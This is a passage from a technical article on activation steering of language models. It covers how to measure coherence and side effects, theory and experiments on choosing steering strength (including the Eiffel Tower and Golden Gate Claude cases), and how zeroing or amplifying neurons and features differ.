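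Izawa and colleagues' judge scores coherence from 0 to 100, based on both the question and the answer. On its scale, 0 is text that isn't valid English, 50 is rambling, and 100 is an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a 75 percent probability of 60 and a 25 percent probability of 40 give 55. This scale picks up gradual decline better than a three-step scale does. The judge's instructions are slightly contradictory, because they require an answer to be free of hallucinations to score 100 but also say that a completely incorrect answer "could still score 100 if it is coherent".

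### Early collapse that standard benchmarks miss

Many steering papers use standard benchmarks to show that a model still works. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from school to professional level, is a common choice. The score is the share of correct answers, so a model that gets 140 of 200 questions right scores 70 percent, and one more wrong answer after steering lowers that to 69.5 percent. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

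Izawa and colleagues compared such benchmarks with their coherence judge. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards and away from six personas (evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser"), with 200 replies per setting and five runs.

MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5 percent for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relationship with coherence. It worsened about equally whether the vector amplified or suppressed the persona, whereas coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply with amplification. Scores on IFEval, which tests instructions a program can check, such as a minimum word count, declined only modestly, and coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, except that its perplexity roughly followed the loss of coherence when steering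 amplified a persona.

The sharp contrast between the MMLU scores and the text may be due to the length of the replies. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, and this study steered only the tokens of the reply, so there was little steered text in which errors could build up. In a long reply, each odd word becomes part of the context for the next one. Izawa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

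MMLU is still useful for detecting lost knowledge. A model can lose knowledge and stay fluent, and a coherence judge that accepts wrong answers will miss the loss. The MMLU score changed only for the hallucinating persona, where the vector pushed the model towards making things up.

### Broken text that contains the right word

Bhalla and colleagues count a steering attempt as successful if the intended word or phrase appears in the output. One reply names a favorite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and then repeats the word until it runs out of space. It counts as a success, but it scored only 3 with the coherence judge, compared with 7 for a readable reply about yoga retreats. A user who raises the steering strength until the keyword appears reliably could end up with text like this.

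More sophisticated classifiers have the same weakness. In the humor series above, the reply at strength 1.5 scored 86.9 for humor and 10.7 for coherence. An evaluation therefore needs to measure coherence separately from the intended effect.

### How far to trust a judge

Judges agree with people quite well on obvious cases. Izawa and colleagues showed three people pairs of replies and asked which reply was more coherent. The people agreed with the judge 91.7 percent of the time, but each pair combined a reply the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30. The test provides little evidence about whether the judge can tell a 65 from an 80, and users need help with that distinction when choosing a strength.

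Bhalla and colleagues compared scores from their judge, a Llama model, with human ratings of 100 outputs from each of four models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 0.94 for Llama-3-8B. But some individual scores were odd. A reply that kept repeating the word "initially" received a 5, the same score as a readable reply about practicing yoga. Scores from a rule-based grammar checker agreed closely with the judge's overall, but the checker doesn't measure whether a reply answers the prompt.

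Instruction following seems to be the hardest of the three qualities to rate. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the judge's ratings of 1,200 steered texts with its authors' own, on the same 0–2 scales. Agreement was sufficient for concept and fluency but weaker for instruction following. In 176 cases, about 15 percent, the judge gave a 2 where the human gave a 1. If the other two ratings are 2, that difference raises the harmonic mean from 1.5 to 2.

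Two judges can also disagree with each other. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), judges from different model families decided whether a steered reply, an unsteered one or neither was better. They agreed on 59.2 percent of 7,200 comparisons, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. Rewording the judge's instructions changed individual verdicts about as much as switching judges did.

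Averaging reduces this kind of noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the mean is 4 points for 25 independent replies and 1.4 points for 200. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every reply. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with experts on 320 unsteered summaries, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on coherence was 0.50 and 0.59, but on fluency it was −0.42 and −0.11, worse than chance. One possible cause is that the instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case.

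Formatting could also affect how a judge rates steered text. The people who checked Izawa and colleagues' replies noticed that incoherent ones often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks. A judge that penalizes capitals would rate many of those replies correctly but for the wrong reason, and would also mark down a coherent reply that used capitals.

A judge's reported agreement with humans also depends on which humans did the rating. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries from two groups of people. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

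### The smallest useful set of checks

No single measure catches all the failures, but most of them are easy to catch with the right one.

| Failure | What catches it | What can miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No visible change | Concept rating | Every measure of text quality |
| Awkward or rambling text | Coherence judge | Repetition share, MMLU |
| Ignoring the prompt | Judge that sees the prompt | Fluency rating, perplexity, grammar checker |
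| Endless repetition | Repetition share | Perplexity, keyword match |
| Gibberish | Coherence judge | Repetition share, keyword match |
| Switch of language | Language detector | Repetition share, fluency rating |
| Lost knowledge in fluent text | Test with known answers | Coherence judge |

Measuring coherence alone requires at least a repetition count and a judge that sees the prompt, both applied to replies long enough for a loop to develop. Adding a language detector takes almost no effort. A short test with known answers can detect damage that a reader wouldn't notice. The concept rating is also needed, because a steering strength of zero would pass all the other checks.

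Each check needs an unsteered run on the same prompts for comparison. The humorous reply in the first table scored only 78.3 before any steering, so a steered score of 75 there would mean almost no loss. *Mind the Coherence Gap* reports its results for Goodfire's Auto Steer as a drop of about 0.6 points from the unsteered score. Reading the few replies with the lowest scores takes minutes and shows whether broken text or capital letters lowered the judge's scores.

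## Choosing the strength

The usable range lies between strengths too low to change the reply and strengths so high that the reply turns into nonsense. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which presents a way to find features across a model's layers, treats the point where side effects overwhelm the intended change as a limit common to every method that changes activations. The width of the usable range depends on the model, the layer, the concept and the prompt. Sometimes there is no usable range, because the text becomes incoherent before the intended effect appears.

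### Why a strong push drowns out the prompt

Each block rescales the residual stream to a standard length before processing it, so anything a user adds makes the model's own results a smaller share of the block's input.

Suppose the stream vector has length r and the user adds a push of length p at right angles to it. The sum has length √(r² + p²). After rescaling, the original part is r/√(r² + p²) times its usual size. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, r is about 15.

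| Length of push | Length of sum | Original part after rescaling | Push after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 | 16.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 33.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 52.2 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

At 7.5, the next block still reads the prompt at nearly full size. At 50, everything the model has worked out about the prompt arrives at 29 percent of its usual size. Many neurons respond only when their input is strong enough, so a signal that weak may fail to activate them at all. (The right angle is a reasonable assumption, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.)

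A strength that works at one layer is a poor guide to the strength needed at another, because the same push has very different effects at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the residual stream vector grows roughly in proportion to the layer number. A push of 7.5 is 2.5 times as long as that vector at layer 3, but only 0.28 times as long at layer 27.

Rescaling explains why a large enough push must ruin the text, but not the strength at which the text breaks down. This same model can collapse into repetition at a strength of 11, even though the original part is still 0.81 of its usual size. Something must amplify the damage, most likely the build-up of odd words over a long reply.

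### A theory of steering strength

In *Towards understanding steering strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau analyze the effect of steering strength in a simplified model. Every context has its own vector, which one linear step turns into token scores. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means, which is the average vector of contexts that show the target concept minus the average of contexts that don't.

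Under these assumptions, steering with strength α changes the probability of a token z from p(z) to

p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the token is after contexts that show the concept than after the others. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and negative for all others.

Take a vocabulary of three words and steer towards joy, with made-up values for M.

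| Strength | "happiness" (M = 2) | "smile" (M = 1) | "table" (M = −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

As the strength increases, "smile" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "happiness" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token follows this pattern except those with the highest M, which only rise, and those with the lowest, which only fall. Tokens of the target concept also peak at higher strengths than other tokens do. At strength 2, the model is almost sure to write a joyful word, and two such words are still likely. At strength 5, practically all the probability is on one word, so the model repeats it.

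The second theorem shows that the probability of a whole target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. In the example, it rises from 0.10 at strength 0 to 0.49, 0.91 and 0.99 at strengths 1, 2 and 3. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that most other concepts return to their unsteered probabilities at very high strengths, but under the theorem's formula those probabilities go to zero.

The third theorem gives the cost, measured as cross-entropy, which is the steered model's average surprise at ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase is about

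½ · V · α²,

where V is the variance of M over the tokens that the unsteered model would produce. In the example V is 0.41, so the cost is about 0.002 at strength 0.1 and 0.008 at strength 0.2. Doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. Small pushes are therefore cheap, but none is free.

That last conclusion depends on assuming perfect training, since a model that already matches its data can only get worse at predicting it. Predicting ordinary text less well also isn't quite the same as losing quality, because a user who asked for joyful text wanted the model to depart from ordinary text.

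For very large strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues consider a real transformer, with attention blocks and rescaling. Rescaling limits how much the later blocks can add, while the push keeps growing with the strength. The token scores therefore settle at values that depend only on the pushed direction, as the first section described, and the cross-entropy levels off.

The theorems cover difference-of-means vectors but not autoencoder features, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave to future work. But the formula for token probabilities follows from the linear last step alone, so it holds for any added vector if M(z) is how much that vector raises the score of token z. In the simplified model, pushing along a neuron's output vector w would therefore make the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall too. However, the tokens that end up most probable may be unrelated to the neuron's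 label.

### How the predictions held up

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They used twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and math, and applied the steering vector at every position of the prompt.

The rise and fall in the probability of single tokens appeared across models and concepts. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steering towards joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" when steering towards math. Steering an early layer worked less well, and the most likely tokens were often unrelated to the concept. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at high strengths in every model.

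The predicted S-shaped curve for whole concepts matched the results less well, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the prediction "more often true than false". To test it, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a judge model decide whether the concept was present. Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. For Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, much of the early rise came from the judge, which counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a stricter instruction removed most of it. In other cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

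Under its standard instructions, the judge accepts any word linked to the concept, even in a senseless sentence, so the concept curves can't show the strength at which the text stops being coherent. The experiments support the general shape of the response to strength well, but the theory doesn't provide a specific value that a user could enter in a tool.

To choose a strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first finding the point at which the output clearly degenerates or stops depending on the prompt. Among lower strengths, the user then picks the one that brings out the concept most without raising cross-entropy by more than a fixed amount.

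### The Eiffel Tower experiment

In May 2024 Anthropic briefly put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that the company had turned up the strength of a single feature. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the experimenters tried to do the same with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They searched Neuronpedia and found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

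The experimenters scaled the feature's direction to length 1, multiplied it by the strength and added the result to the stream. For the sweep, they used 50 prompts and replies of up to 256 tokens. A judge model gave each reply the three ratings that Wu and colleagues introduced. The experimenters also tracked how repetitive each reply was, how improbable it was under the unsteered model and whether it contained the word "Eiffel".

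At low strengths, the concept rating stayed at 0, and the ratings for fluency and instruction following stayed near 2. At about half the typical length of the stream, the tower began to appear in replies, and fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. At still higher strengths, all three ratings fell as replies turned into strings like "E E E E E".

The fall in the concept rating is consistent with the second theorem on steering strength, in which the target concept only gains. The theorem counts tokens that belong to the concept, whereas the rating depends on whether the judge can recognize the concept in the reply, and a judge wouldn't recognize the Eiffel Tower in a row of capital E's.

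The best strength, judged by the harmonic mean of the three ratings, was close to the point where replies began to break down. The experimenters describe it as about half the stream's length (7.5) and as about twice the feature's highest recorded activation (9.5), both of which are rounded descriptions of one value. At that strength, the ratings were about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency. Their arithmetic mean is 1.08, below the 1.33 of an unsteered reply, so choosing by the arithmetic mean would mean not steering.

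The curve was also noisy. Some replies at a given strength were good and others failed completely, so the best value is uncertain even with 50 prompts per strength.

### Why the score was 0.44

The experimenters then ran the best strength on 400 prompts, with replies of up to 512 tokens. The average ratings were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these three averages is

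3 / (1/1.03 + 1/1.35 + 1/0.78) ≈ 1.0.

But the reported score is 0.44, because the experimenters took the harmonic mean of each reply's three ratings and then averaged the results. A reply with a 0 on any rating therefore scores 0, even though its other ratings still raise the three averages.

A reply's harmonic mean is 0 if any rating is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56 percent of the replies failed on at least one rating. For example, 60 failures and 40 replies with an average of 1.1 would give 0.44.

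Even the best single strength for this feature failed on more than half of the prompts. By comparison, the unsteered model scored 1.67 when its system prompt told it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. Later sections describe how to improve the steered replies somewhat.

### One prompt breaks where another barely changes

So many attempts fail partly because different prompts need different strengths. The experimenters tried two prompts with the same feature on Neuronpedia.

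| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Who are you?" | The model says it is a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

Neither strength works for both prompts. A strength in between might, but with only a few example replies it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

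The theory's formula for token probabilities offers a reason to expect such differences. A steered token overtakes a competitor when the push has made up for its lower starting probability, which happens at

α = ln(p_competitor / p_target) / (M_target − M_competitor).

In the joy example, "happiness" starts 90 times less likely than "table" and overtakes it at a strength of ln(90)/3 = 1.5. If the prompt made "happiness" 8,100 times less likely, overtaking "table" would take a strength of 3.0. At that strength, replies to an open-ended prompt would already have lost most of their variety. The same strength can be too weak for a question about business ideas, which ties the reply to a topic far from Paris, and nearly too strong for "Who are you?", which constrains the reply less.

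Choosing a strength from a single test prompt is therefore risky. A user who tunes the slider on a question about the model's identity will probably settle on a value too low for practical requests. If they tune it on a practical request instead, the value may be so high that the model answers open-ended questions with gibberish.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

The best-known measurement of a usable range is in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024). Researchers steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and gave the model two knowledge tests, MMLU and the medical test PubMedQA.

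MMLU accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA results were similar. Anthropic was surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features. But the test used only nine strengths to cover 40 units, so it could easily have missed moderate differences between features. For example, features with limits of 6 and 9 would look alike if the next strength tested after 5 was 10.

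The result also differs from that of Izawa and colleagues, who found that MMLU scores barely changed even at strengths that made the text incoherent. This may be because Izawa and colleagues steered only the tokens of the reply, whereas Anthropic also steered the question. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered the prompt as well, and found that MMLU scores fell as the strength increased. Steering that distorts how the model reads the question can make even a one-letter answer less accurate.

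Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) raise a different objection in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. The curve shows where the model keeps its abilities, but not whether steering has any effect there. A feature with no effect would pass the test perfectly. Anthropic's other results partly answer this, because several of the features considerably changed the model's answers on bias and politics between −5 and 5. That isn't evidence that all 29 features have an effect in that range, let alone the millions that nobody tested.

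The figure of 5 is therefore best read as a historical result about one model and a few of its features. Users can't apply it to a current tool, partly because Anthropic's post doesn't define a strength of 1 and refers readers to the original paper for details.

### Why Golden Gate Claude survived

In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest activation a feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. They clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times this maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. They clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to 5 times its maximum and one for errors in code to 3 times. They typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. The public demo may have used a different strength from the paper's example.

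For the Eiffel Tower feature, 5 to 10 times the maximum would be a strength of about 24 to 48, but on Llama, strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. Why could Claude be steered so much more strongly?

The push may have been smaller than it sounds, because a multiple of a feature's maximum doesn't measure the push relative to the stream's length. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is nearly a third of the stream's length, so 10 times the maximum is more than three times the stream's length. If the bridge feature's maximum were only a twentieth of the stream's length, 10 times that would be half the stream's length, the strength at which the Llama feature worked best.

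The published details aren't enough to check this. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the stream vectors so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size. A rough estimate makes such a small maximum look doubtful. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. If 300 equally strong features at right angles made up the whole stream, each would contribute 1/√300 of its length, or about 0.06. The bridge feature at its peak would then be slightly weaker than an average active feature. That could be true, but a feature's maximum should be well above average.

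Claude 3 Sonnet may also have been more robust, perhaps because it was a larger model. Anthropic chose the bridge feature out of millions for a demonstration, while the Llama experimenters had one clear candidate in the layer they wanted. Clamping instead of adding probably matters less. It did help in the Eiffel Tower experiment, but the experimenters tried it at the strength they had already found, not at 24 or more.

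It is also unclear how well Claude still performed when steered. The paper shows that a steered reply can be fluent and in character, but that doesn't establish coherence over many prompts. If the 2024 test used the same unit as the paper, a strength of 10 lies outside the range in which MMLU accuracy held up. Golden Gate Claude could have been entertaining to talk to and still noticeably worse at exam questions.

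In both experiments, a single feature had to go beyond its natural maximum to have a clear effect. Templeton and colleagues suspect that related features are normally active together, so one steered alone has to make up for the others. If they are right, a tool that stops at the natural maximum needs to steer several units at once. Goodfire's preview had such a limit. Applied to the Eiffel Tower feature, it would have stopped the slider at 4.77, where the model still behaved almost as it did without steering.

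### Converting between units

Two steering strengths are comparable only if both can be expressed as the length of the change to the residual stream relative to the length of the residual stream vector at that layer. Few sources give enough information to calculate this ratio.

| Source | What a strength of 1 means | Strengths with a useful effect | Push relative to the stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
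| Eiffel Tower experiment | A push of length 1 | About 8 | About 0.5 |
| Neuron Persona Library | A push as long as the median stream vector | 0.5 to 1.25, depending on the neuron | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Templeton and colleagues | The feature's highest recorded activation | 3 to 10, and −5 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Not stated | Up to 5 in either direction | Unknown |
| Ronge and colleagues | The feature's current activation, added once more | 2 to 15, and −2 to −20 | Differs from token to token |
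| Braun and colleagues | One difference-of-means vector | Up to about 2 in either direction | Unknown |

The first two rows are roughly consistent, although one comes from a feature in Llama and the other from single neurons in Qwen3-8B. In both, useful pushes are between half the stream's length and a little more than its full length. Half the stream's length is therefore a sensible place to start a search, but two experiments on models of similar size aren't enough for a general rule.

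Ronge and colleagues describe a quite different unit, in which a coefficient k changes an activation f to f + k·f. A coefficient of 0 changes nothing, −1 sets the activation to zero and −2 reverses its sign. Where the feature is inactive, no coefficient has any effect. Yet a coefficient of 2 on a coffee feature changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee, although the prompt doesn't mention coffee. This may be because the feature also fires on the marker that opens every text.

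Monitor's λ, a fraction of each neuron's extreme activation, would be harder still to convert. The length of the push depends on each neuron's quantile and output vector, and on how closely the steered neurons' output vectors align. Someone with access to the weights can calculate this length, but someone using the web page has to find a workable range of λ by trial and error.

### Model size, concept and layer

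The broadest evidence on how tolerance varies between models comes from Braun and colleagues, who steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used strengths from −5 to 5 and, for most settings, had the models summarize 250 articles. Quality fell substantially in every model beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, but larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the article at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. They suggest that the additional layers of a large model absorb the disturbance, but they didn't test this.

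Size isn't the only thing that matters, though. Ramp Labs found Gemma 3 27B more sensitive to steering than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. (A comparison of an 8B and a 70B model under Goodfire's Auto Steer appears later, with the off-target effects.)

The concept being steered can matter just as much. When Braun and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards positive or negative sentiment, its summaries matched the reference summaries about equally well at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. Steering towards toxicity lowered their quality as soon as the strength exceeded 1, but toxic language appeared only from a strength of 2, so no strength produced toxic language without lowering quality. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which had taught the model to avoid toxic text. At strengths high enough to overcome that training, the model often repeated toxic words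 in a loop.

A model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events to its summaries that weren't in the article. Repetition set in only at higher strengths. A user who raises the strength until the text starts to loop, and then lowers it slightly, may therefore end up at a setting where the summaries read well but contain false statements.

Ronge and colleagues saw similar variation among features of Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient of 2 was enough for a coffee feature, while a sadness feature needed 10 and one for phrases like "would have" needed 15. A changed reply doesn't show that the strength has reached the usable range. With a tennis feature at 1, the sport the model named as its favorite changed from baseball to soccer rather than tennis.

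They also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, caused chaotic behavior in early ones and had little influence in late ones. The growth of the residual stream with depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would produce this pattern if the added vector had the same length in every layer, but their coefficients multiply the feature's own activation, and the activations of the coffee features they checked also grew with depth. A change made in a late layer also has fewer remaining blocks to act on it.

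An instruction in the prompt can reduce the strength a user needs. When Braun and colleagues also told Gemma 3 12B which sentiment to aim for, a strength of 0.5 shifted the sentiment about as far as 1.5 did without the instruction.

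## Choosing the direction and the number of neurons

A user also has to decide whether to weaken or strengthen a concept, and how many neurons to change at once. These decisions depend on each other, because a group of neurons that is safe to set to zero may ruin the text when the user increases their activations.

### Zeroing and strengthening are not mirror images

Zeroing a neuron changes the residual stream by at most the neuron's contribution on that token, which is usually close to zero. Strengthening one has no such limit, because the user picks the target value.

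Training also exposes later layers to inactive neurons all the time, but it may never expose them to fifty highly active neurons on the same token.

Some tools let a user suppress a concept by clamping activations below zero, as Goodfire's preview did for features. This removes the natural limit on suppression, since clamping an inactive feature to −10 changes the residual stream as much as clamping it to +10.

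Setting a neuron below zero may promote a different concept instead of suppressing the original one. In Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, the activation is SiLU(g)·u, where the block computes both g and u from the residual stream. SiLU(g) never falls below about −0.28, but u can take any value. A strongly negative activation therefore usually means that g is large and positive and u is negative, so the neuron writes strongly in the opposite direction. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose output vector promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". Zero is the middle of this neuron's scale, so dragging its slider far below zero would promote "false".

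### Zero is not always "off"

Setting a neuron to zero can raise its activation. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes experiments in which Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues searched Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs models for neurons active mainly on one language, then fixed them at various values. They gave the models factual sentences in one language and checked whether the intervention shifted the odds towards the same answer in another language.

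In the small Gemma model, zeroing the English neurons on Indonesian sentences made English answers more likely in every case, the opposite of what was expected. When Rahmanisa and colleagues instead set the neurons to the 10th percentile of their activations, English answers became more likely in only 10 percent of cases. Zeroing probably had this effect because it raised the neurons' activations. The activation functions in these models return slightly negative values for weak inputs, and English neurons get mostly weak inputs from Indonesian text. If the natural reading of Monitor's sign test is right, the test avoids this problem by leaving a neuron alone wherever its activation has the wrong sign.

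Neurons that carry the answer to a question raise a different difficulty. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs that differ only in the fact they assert. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Let a be such a neuron's activation on the statement the model is reading, a′ its activation on the opposite statement, and m the midpoint between them. Ahmad and colleagues convert any clamp value v into a dose:

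dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its natural activation. At 0, its activation carries no information about which statement the model was given, and at −1, the neuron has the activation for the opposite statement.

Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing the neuron while the model reads the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(1 − 3) = −2. This moves the neuron well past the value that marks a false statement, so the intervention pushes the model toward "false". Clamping the neuron at 2 would be neutral. Ahmad and colleagues found that neurons specialized for the task rarely rest at zero, so the dose from zeroing varies by prompt.

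Clamping to the neuron's average activation is closer to neutral across many prompts, but it can still go wrong on individual prompts. When a neuron's two activations are close together, even a small distance from the midpoint is a large dose, and some doses in the data exceeded 5.

### Strengthening breaks the text sooner

Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a persona broke coherence sooner than suppressing it, for all six personas and both models. Suppression began to damage the text only when it was excessive. The size of the push can't explain the difference, because adding a vector and subtracting it change the stream by the same amount. Izawa and colleagues' explanation is that an extreme persona, unlike a neutral reply, lies outside the range of text the model normally writes.

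If that is right, the damage depends on where steering moves the model, not on the sign of the vector. Strengthening a trait the model already shows in most replies, such as politeness, should leave more room before damage occurs than strengthening cruelty. Suppressing politeness could be riskier than suppressing cruelty. Izawa and colleagues didn't test traits of this kind, so these are predictions from their explanation.

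The language study offers some support because it shows that strengthening many neurons at once doesn't have to wreck a model. Rahmanisa and colleagues ranked neurons by how unevenly they respond to 18 languages and kept those in the most selective 1 percent. That would be about 5,300 of the roughly 530,000 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, or around 300 per language if divided equally. They clamped each neuron to the highest average activation it had reached on any sentence in its language. When the test was in the same language, average accuracy on three benchmarks changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points across six models.

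French neurons fire together on French text, so clamping them all to high values on a French question gives a state close to one the model normally produces. On a question in another language, the same clamp doesn't match the input. For such mismatched pairs, accuracy on XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points on average. Rahmanisa and colleagues also tried a broader set of every neuron active on all sentences of a language, including many that several languages share. Amplifying this set generally lowered performance even in the matching language.

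In most of these benchmarks, the model picks an answer, so the results provide little evidence about long replies. But they suggest that a tool could make strengthening safer by choosing neurons that are active together and taking their values from the same texts. Monitor chooses neurons whose descriptions resemble the user's words, without checking whether they ever fire at the same time.

### Preventing a behavior takes more features than inducing it

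While testing its preview, Goodfire noticed that its autoencoder had learned "echo" features, where several features activate on similar inputs. The training penalty allows this because two features at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Strengthening one of these features was normally enough to induce a behavior, but Goodfire frequently had to set more than one to a negative value to prevent a behavior. Goodfire reported this informally, without counts.

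Goodfire suggests that self-repair could be the cause. Later layers might amplify a single feature when it is strengthened but restore it when it is suppressed. The idea goes back to *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author also led Goodfire's research on the preview. They found that when they removed the output of one attention layer, another layer compensated, and that late MLP layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) saw compensation on all kinds of ordinary text, even after removing a single attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention block. The compensation was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head.

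Ahmad and colleagues argue that no repair is taking place. They examined 81 units in later layers, most of them chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed linearly with the dose to the main neurons. Of those 68, 52 worked against the main neurons even in the unmodified model.

Suppose a main neuron adds 5 to the score for "true" and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2, for a net effect of 3. If a user removes the main neuron's signal, the later neuron also stops subtracting, so the score drops by only 3. The user might have expected a drop of 5, so it looks as if the model had compensated for the other 2.

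This account doesn't explain Goodfire's asymmetry. Doubling the main neuron's signal would also double the opposition, and the score would rise by 3, because a linear response dampens increases and decreases equally. To explain the asymmetry, the opposing neurons would have to reach a limit when the signal exceeds its natural range. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test doses above 1, though they did find that the response levels off at extreme doses in the other direction. Sixteen of their units reinforced the signal, which could amplify the effect of strengthening a neuron, but this reinforcement would also weaken when the signal weakened.

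Redundancy explains the asymmetry with fewer assumptions, because it doesn't require later layers to respond to the intervention. For example, if three echo features carry a concept and later layers act on it when any one of them is active, turning on one feature is enough to induce the behavior, but preventing it requires turning off all three. Goodfire's observation fits both explanations, but redundancy seems likelier because the observation was made on features that have echoes. The self-repair studies also concern attention layers, attention heads and a one-word verdict, which are quite different from a chat reply under a steered feature.

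Goodfire also conjectures that a concept may be spread over several layers, which would make it harder to suppress. An autoencoder at layer 19 would capture only part of the concept, and later layers would add the rest after the intervention. Monitor is less exposed to this problem because it can select neurons from any layer.

How well suppression works matters in practice because users seem to try it first. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers use a steering tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven relied mainly on suppression. The tasks encouraged this, since participants had to correct mistakes caused by an unwanted influence, such as a word written across the picture. The slider also ran only from zero to double the natural activation, so it couldn't switch on anything inactive.

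### Monitor's number-comparison experiment

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often picks 9.11 as larger than 9.8, a well-known mistake among language models. Transluce used this mistake to test Monitor's method of deactivating a concept. Transluce gave the model 1,280 number comparisons and zeroed different groups of neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 55% |
| 500 at random | 54–57% |
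| 500 for Bible verses | 76% |
| A combined set | 79% in Transluce's table, 77% in its text |

With 1,280 questions, the standard error of a score near 55 percent is about 1.4 points, so the random sets made no detectable difference. Steering the Bible-verse neurons led the model to answer about 270 more questions correctly than it did unsteered, far more than chance could explain. It is unclear whether the combined set is better still, because the gap to 76 percent is one or three points, depending on which of Transluce's two figures is right. The standard error of that gap is about 1.7 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

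Neurons for Bible verses affect arithmetic, possibly because they lead the model to read the numbers as chapter and verse, and verse 9:8 comes before verse 9:11. Alternatively, the description may name only one of the things these neurons respond to. If they also respond to pairs of numbers in dates, section headings or software versions, zeroing them removes a general tendency to read the digits after the point as a whole number, which has little to do with the Bible.

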